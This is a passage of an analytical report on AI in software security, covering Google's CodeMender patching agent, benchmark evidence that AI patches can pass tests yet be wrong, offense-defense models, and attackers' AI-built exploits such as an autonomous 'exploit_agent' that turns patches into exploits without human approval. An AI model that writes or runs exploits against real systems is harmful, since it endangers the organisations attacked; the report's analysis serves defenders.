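CodeMender passes a patch to a person only after these checks. When Google announced the agent, Google researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, and the project's maintainers could then accept or reject it.

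Another of Google's examples involved the lifetime of an object, the period during which a program may safely use a piece of data. The project generated some of its C code automatically, and CodeMender modified the generator. Changes made only to generated code usually disappear the next time the generator runs.

### Preventing whole classes of flaw

CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone has found a particular flaw. Google tried this on libwebp, a widely used image compression library. In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp as part of a "zero-click" attack, one that needs no action from the victim, on iPhones.

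CodeMender annotated parts of libwebp to specify how much memory each pointer can safely access. The compiler uses these annotations to insert checks that stop the program if it tries to read or write outside the permitted area. Adding the annotations can cause errors elsewhere in the code, so the agent compiles the program, corrects any errors and uses a model to check that each changed function still does the same job.

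Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made the 2023 flaw impossible to exploit, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code. The annotations offer more lasting protection than a single patch because the checks also cover overflows nobody has found. But the underlying mistakes remain, and an attacker may still be able to crash the program. The checks also work only in copies of libwebp compiled with the option switched on, and they don't stop other kinds of flaw.

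### The first 72 fixes

In October 2025 Popa and Flynn reported that Google had "upstreamed" 72 security fixes over six months to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. "Upstreamed" normally means that the maintainers have accepted a change into the main version of their software, so 72 is probably the number of accepted fixes.

There is some doubt about this, because Google later says in the announcement only that "many" of the submitted patches had been accepted. Google didn't say how many it had submitted, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from the 72. It also didn't separate repairs of known flaws from preventive changes like those in libwebp.

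That number is dated. In July 2026, nine months later, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) still gave 72 as the result of the research phase. Google's own announcements that month described new ways to use CodeMender but gave no updated total.

### Three uses in 2026

Google responded most directly to the complaint about missing patches on 29 July 2026, when it connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when the fuzzer finds an eligible flaw, it sends CodeMender the crash details and the surrounding code. The agent investigates several possible causes in parallel and drafts a patch. Google then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its tests. If the patch passes these checks, OSS-Fuzz attaches it to the report.

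The service covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++. Enrolled projects get patches automatically unless they opt out, but Google says it withholds them from any project whose rules restrict AI-written code. During the trial, Google's engineers review each patch before maintainers see it.

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. The arrangement should reduce that effort, and FFmpeg could benefit because it is written in C and has a backlog of OSS-Fuzz reports. However, the arrangement applies to flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds. Google did not promise to attach patches to Big Sleep's reports, the ones FFmpeg's developers had criticized.

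Google had opened CodeMender to its cloud customers in preview a week earlier. The commercial version searches a customer's code and, like Mantis, tests suspected flaws with trial exploits, which it runs in an isolated environment that the customer controls. It then proposes a patch. It supports seven main languages or language groups, including Python, Java and Rust as well as C and C++, so its scope is much wider than that of the OSS-Fuzz service.

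Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* advertises that customers can "eliminate manual verification and patching". The same page says a developer must review and approve every patch before it enters the code. CodeMender may save developers much of the work of writing a fix, but they still have to understand it.

The evidence in the launch announcement is mostly praise from customers. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) quotes a security manager at the share-trading company Robinhood, who said that CodeMender found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools had missed. The announcement gives no success rate for the patches. Google also offers a version that uses Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model trained for security work, but only to a small group of governments and trusted partners.

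Google uses a separate pipeline to repair its own cloud software. Betz and Shah describe four agents that work in sequence. The first reproduces the crash, the second traces the code path that led to it, and the third writes a patch. The fourth recompiles the program and runs its tests, and only patches that pass go to a human reviewer.

After each job, another agent studies the records and any human feedback, and saves the approaches that worked so they can be reused. Betz and Shah say this has raised the share of flaws the system fixes, but they don't give the rate before or after.

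### Whether the patches are sound

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, offers a more independent test of automatic patching, though it did not test CodeMender. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11.

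This is good evidence that AI systems could already produce many working patches cheaply in 2025. But contest organisers know which flaws they planted and can prepare tests for them, an advantage maintainers rarely have with a newly discovered flaw. A patch can also pass every available test and still be wrong.

Wang, Pradel and Liu measured this problem in 2025 for ordinary bugs in Python programs. They studied patches by AI agents that a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had counted as correct. About 8% failed tests that the programs' developers had written but the benchmark hadn't run. Nearly 30% made the program behave differently from the developers' own fix. A difference isn't necessarily an error, but the researchers examined a sample of these patches by hand and judged more than a quarter to be definitely incorrect.

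The models in that study are now old, and these weren't security patches, so the percentages are a poor guide to CodeMender's error rate today. But the underlying difficulty remains, because developers write tests mainly to check that a program does what its users want, while attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. A patch that blocks the one input in a report may not block a slightly different one.

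Maintainers therefore can't accept a patch on good test results alone. In the discussion on frontpage, a developer who had received many patches for multimedia libraries from security researchers wrote that the patches often had to be rewritten. Someone who knows the project well has to decide whether a patch fixes the cause or hides the symptom, and whether similar flaws remain nearby. CodeMender's search for root causes addresses the right problem, but that doesn't show how often it succeeds.

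Google gave no acceptance rate or error rate when it announced CodeMender, the cloud service or the OSS-Fuzz patches. It gave more evidence of this kind in 2024, when it reported that Gemini had fixed 15% of one group of bugs. The most useful figures would be the share of patches that maintainers accept unchanged and the share that later turn out to be incomplete. Google's engineers could also count the patches they reject before maintainers see them. Kilian and Ingram describe this human review as temporary, and publishing the rejection rate would help maintainers judge whether Google can safely end it.

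## Whether AI has helped defenders more than attackers

Google argued in 2024 that AI would help defenders more than attackers. Agents such as Big Sleep and CodeMender can now find and repair real flaws, but attackers can use similar models on the same code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that whether and how AI shifts the balance matters more than which side is ahead.

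### Why finding more flaws could favour defenders

In theory, AI can help defenders more than attackers because a given program contains a finite number of flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find only a few, they will mostly find different ones, and the attacker can use nearly all of theirs. As both find more, their lists overlap more, and the attacker can't use the flaws that the defender has fixed.

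Garfinkel and Dafoe turned this into a simple model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). If a system has N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold this many that the defender has missed:

A × (N − D) / N

When both sides search harder, the result first rises and then falls to zero. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

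In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, which is too favorable to defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. For a share f of the flaws they find, defenders write a patch and get users to install it in time. Attackers then have 1,000 × p × (1 − p × f) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds (p) | Defenders fix half in time (f = 0.5) | Defenders fix 80% in time (f = 0.8) | Defenders fix all in time (f = 1) |
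|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 375 | 300 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 495 | 252 | 90 |

The speed of fixing hardly matters when both sides find few flaws, but it decides the outcome when they find most of them. If defenders fix only half of their finds in time, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 gives attackers five times as many usable flaws. Even perfect fixing only brings the number back to 90, so defenders gain only if both sides find still more. At p = 0.99 with perfect fixing, attackers would have about 10 usable flaws left.

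The example leaves out the head start defenders get by searching code before release, as Google does when it scans changes to Chrome each day.

The example also assumes that the vulnerabilities attackers find are unrelated to those defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap would help defenders. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects a good deal of overlap when both sides run the same AI model on the same code. However, attackers can try to avoid this overlap, and they already favour code that automated fuzzing doesn't cover.

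Chauvin guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, later models will find fewer old flaws in that code, and defenders should eventually win. But Chauvin expects a rough 2026 and 2027, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger. Some industrial equipment and household devices never get updates.

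Google also expects a difficult transition. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), predicted that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but warned of "a critical window of risk" before then.

### Organisations that don't keep up

The theory also assumes that defenders respond to the threat by investing more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most firms don't. These "trailing-edge organizations", as the paper calls them, rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey it cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

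Murphy and Stone think many of these firms have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and concentrate on targets likely to pay. AI reduces the labour an attack needs, so it could make weakly defended firms worth attacking for the first time. This is a serious problem for Google's argument that AI helps the least skilled most, because unskilled defenders benefit only if they adopt the new tools, but become more attractive targets whether or not they do.

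Murphy and Stone acknowledge that firms using well-protected devices and cloud services benefit from their suppliers' work. But many of these firms also run software of their own that no supplier will fix. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to spend more on security mainly after an attack has done substantial damage.

Chauvin's figures for 2025 indicate roughly how many more flaws attackers could exploit. The US agency CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws that year, while about 4,000 received a "critical" severity rating. Chauvin attributes the gap mostly to attackers' lack of time. That is probably too simple, since CISA's list is incomplete and some critical flaws are in software that few people use. Still, AI that writes exploits would make more of the remaining flaws worth attacking.

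### What attackers have done with AI

In July 2025, Google had not yet seen attackers use AI agents. In May 2026, it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit was a Python program that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, and the criminal group that wrote it planned to use it against many targets at once.

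Google's analysts had high confidence that a model had helped both find and exploit the flaw. Their clues included textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and used the model only to write the code.

It isn't clear what stopped the attack. Google wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that the company's discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" its use. SiliconANGLE reports that the group's mistakes probably hindered the attack.

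As of September 2026, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. That changed in November, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Google's analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it finds a likely flaw, a language model drafts an exploit, and the system runs it without human approval.

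The same server held data stolen from victims, so the operator was clearly attacking real organisations. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords, and Riley doesn't say how much of the data was stolen using the AI-written exploits. The find is strong evidence that attackers have automated the step from patch to exploit, but it doesn't show how often the automation succeeds.

A case from late August suggests how little time defenders may now have. Attackers had combined two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits, so even a policy of patching within two weeks would not have kept a firm safe. The campaign went on to hit hundreds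 of organisations, and in one of them the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

Google's analysts say that, for now, attackers' autonomous tools leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. This helps only organisations that watch their networks for intruders, and Murphy and Stone note that many firms haven't installed standard intrusion-detection software.

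### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) examined vulnerabilities disclosed or exploited since January 2025. It found that monthly disclosures had more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

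Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the flaws found by AI looked more dangerous than the rest. Half could let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of flaws found by other means. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others.

Google's researchers think the difference arises mostly because security teams often point their agents at sensitive systems. It doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws. Many AI-found flaws also aren't identified in the public record, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting an entry.

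Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The number that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 to 75, which is about a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes researchers who attribute the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosures.

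The figures only partly support that explanation. Zero-days also increased, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. If the totals include zero-days, they account for about three of the additional flaws attackers exploited each month, and flaws that were already public account for about four.

One case in the study shows how defenders' discoveries can help attackers. An AI research agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The flaw was dangerous before Hacktron found it and needed fixing, but customers who took a week to install the patch were exposed to six groups of attackers.

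*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes a more optimistic conclusion from the security company VulnCheck's review of early 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first.

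VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication had also held steady at roughly 200. This is some of the best evidence for Google's side, because the number of published flaws was rising quickly. However, 14 is a small number, and attackers had had little time to exploit the newest flaws. VulnCheck also counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months. It counts exploitation more broadly than Google does, so the two companies' percentages aren't comparable.

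The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the percentage exploited holds steady. Chauvin puts the 2025 total at about 48,000 CVEs. By late September 2026, CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs for the year, and experts projected 96,000 for the whole year, according to Greig. If that projection holds and the share exploited stays the same, attackers would exploit about twice as many flaws as in 2025.

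### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

According to Google's 2026 policy paper, the time to exploit fell from 1.3 years in 2020 to 1.6 days in 2026. This is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack, so a shorter one gives defenders less time to patch.

The 1.6-day figure matches the one on the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. The clock uses about 3,500 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives the clock's medians as 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021 and 4 hours for 2024.

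Part of this fall may come from how the clock is calculated. If attackers always exploited half of each year's flaws after two weeks and the other half after three years, the average delay for flaws disclosed in 2020 would be about a year and a half. For flaws disclosed in early 2026, the average would be two weeks, because the three-year cases couldn't have happened yet. If the clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, as its figures suggest, it would show a large fall even though attackers were no faster.

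In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) raises other problems. Few organisations tracked exploitation in 2018, so attacks from that time may have entered the records only years later, which would make the delays look longer. The date on a CVE entry can also be later than the day the flaw became public, which can make an ordinary exploit look like a zero-day. The clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, counted 89.

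The site also defined its measure inconsistently, as the time until an attack in one place and the time until an exploit was available in another. In its own description of its method, Zero Day Clock counts demonstration code posted on GitHub as the start of exploitation, but Jericho quotes another page that excludes such code. Jericho concluded that the trend reflected skewed data more than anything else, but couldn't prove this without the raw data.

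Other measures give very different results. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's own consultancy, puts the mean at minus seven days, so attacks in its data come on average a week before the patch. VulnCheck's median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

VulnCheck's figure is the better guide to the trend because it covers all flaws whose exploitation came to light in a given period, whatever their age, so it can still capture long delays. It fell by a third, which suggests that attackers are getting faster, though by far less than the clock implies. Even that drop may overstate the change, because a surge in new vulnerabilities gives attackers more recent flaws to exploit, which lowers the median.

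### The backlog of fixes

Repairs also seem to lag behind discoveries. By July 2026 Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in other people's software. Only 126 of them, about 0.5%, had led to published CVEs, according to Poireault. This percentage doesn't measure how many flaws were repaired, because maintainers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE, and several findings can concern the same flaw.

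The evidence of a backlog is clearer among the organisations that have to install patches. Chauvin writes that many have tens of thousands of unresolved vulnerabilities in their systems and take several weeks, on average, to deal with one.

Attackers can't see Anthropic's unpublished findings, so they would still have to find the flaws themselves. By July, VulnCheck knew of only one flaw from the project that attackers had exploited. But attackers' models are improving too, and the volunteers who struggled with Big Sleep's reports to FFmpeg can't speed up their repairs at the same rate.

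### Google's policy requests in 2026

Google has grown more confident since 2024, when it admitted in a report that reversing the attackers' advantage was "by no means assured". Its current policy page, *Strengthening security and protecting critical infrastructure*, describes a "once-in-a-generation moment" and says that AI helps Google "detect and fix vulnerabilities in seconds". At best, that speed applies to drafting a patch, not to reviewing or installing it.

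The page lists four priorities: AI for cyber defence, the security of AI systems themselves, encryption that future quantum computers can't break, and the security of software supply chains. The security of AI systems was already a theme in 2024, when Google Cloud's recommendations included secure design and limits on autonomous cyber defences.

This page omits Google's more contentious requests from 2024, for limits on users' right to opt out of AI security systems and for freedom to train models on public data. The page is only a summary, so Google may still hold those positions. Google promises that protections in its own products will be "always on" by default, which is easier to justify because it concerns Google's own choices. None of the four priorities deals directly with the slowest part of defence, which is getting patches onto the machines of organisations with little money or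 expertise.

### Early access for trusted defenders

Google has also tried to give defenders a head start by offering some of them its strongest models first. In autumn 2026, it offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected defenders through the Fairwind Program before offering it to the general public. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the program as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners.

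Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that these defenders and Google's own teams were to receive a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Ordinary safeguards can hinder defenders because a request to write an exploit looks much the same whether it is meant to test a system or break into it. Google said it needed the extra time to strengthen the safeguards for everyone else.

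The earlier illustration shows why a head start could help defenders. If they find 90% of the flaws while attackers find only 10%, and they fix half of their finds in time, attackers have 55 usable flaws. Once attackers also find 90%, they have 495. Early access helps most if defenders use the time to get fixes installed as well as find more flaws. It helps only while attackers lack comparable tools, and the operator of exploit_agent had already connected it to several frontier models.

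The main objection is that small organisations are left out. Google partly addresses this with Scan for Good, a programme in which its security company Wiz scans critical public infrastructure and fixes dangerous weaknesses for free. Google says that Argon found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether a patch existed. Secrecy makes sense if the flaw was still unpatched, but it means that a hospital outside the programme has to wait for its supplier to send a fix, and then needs someone on staff to install it.
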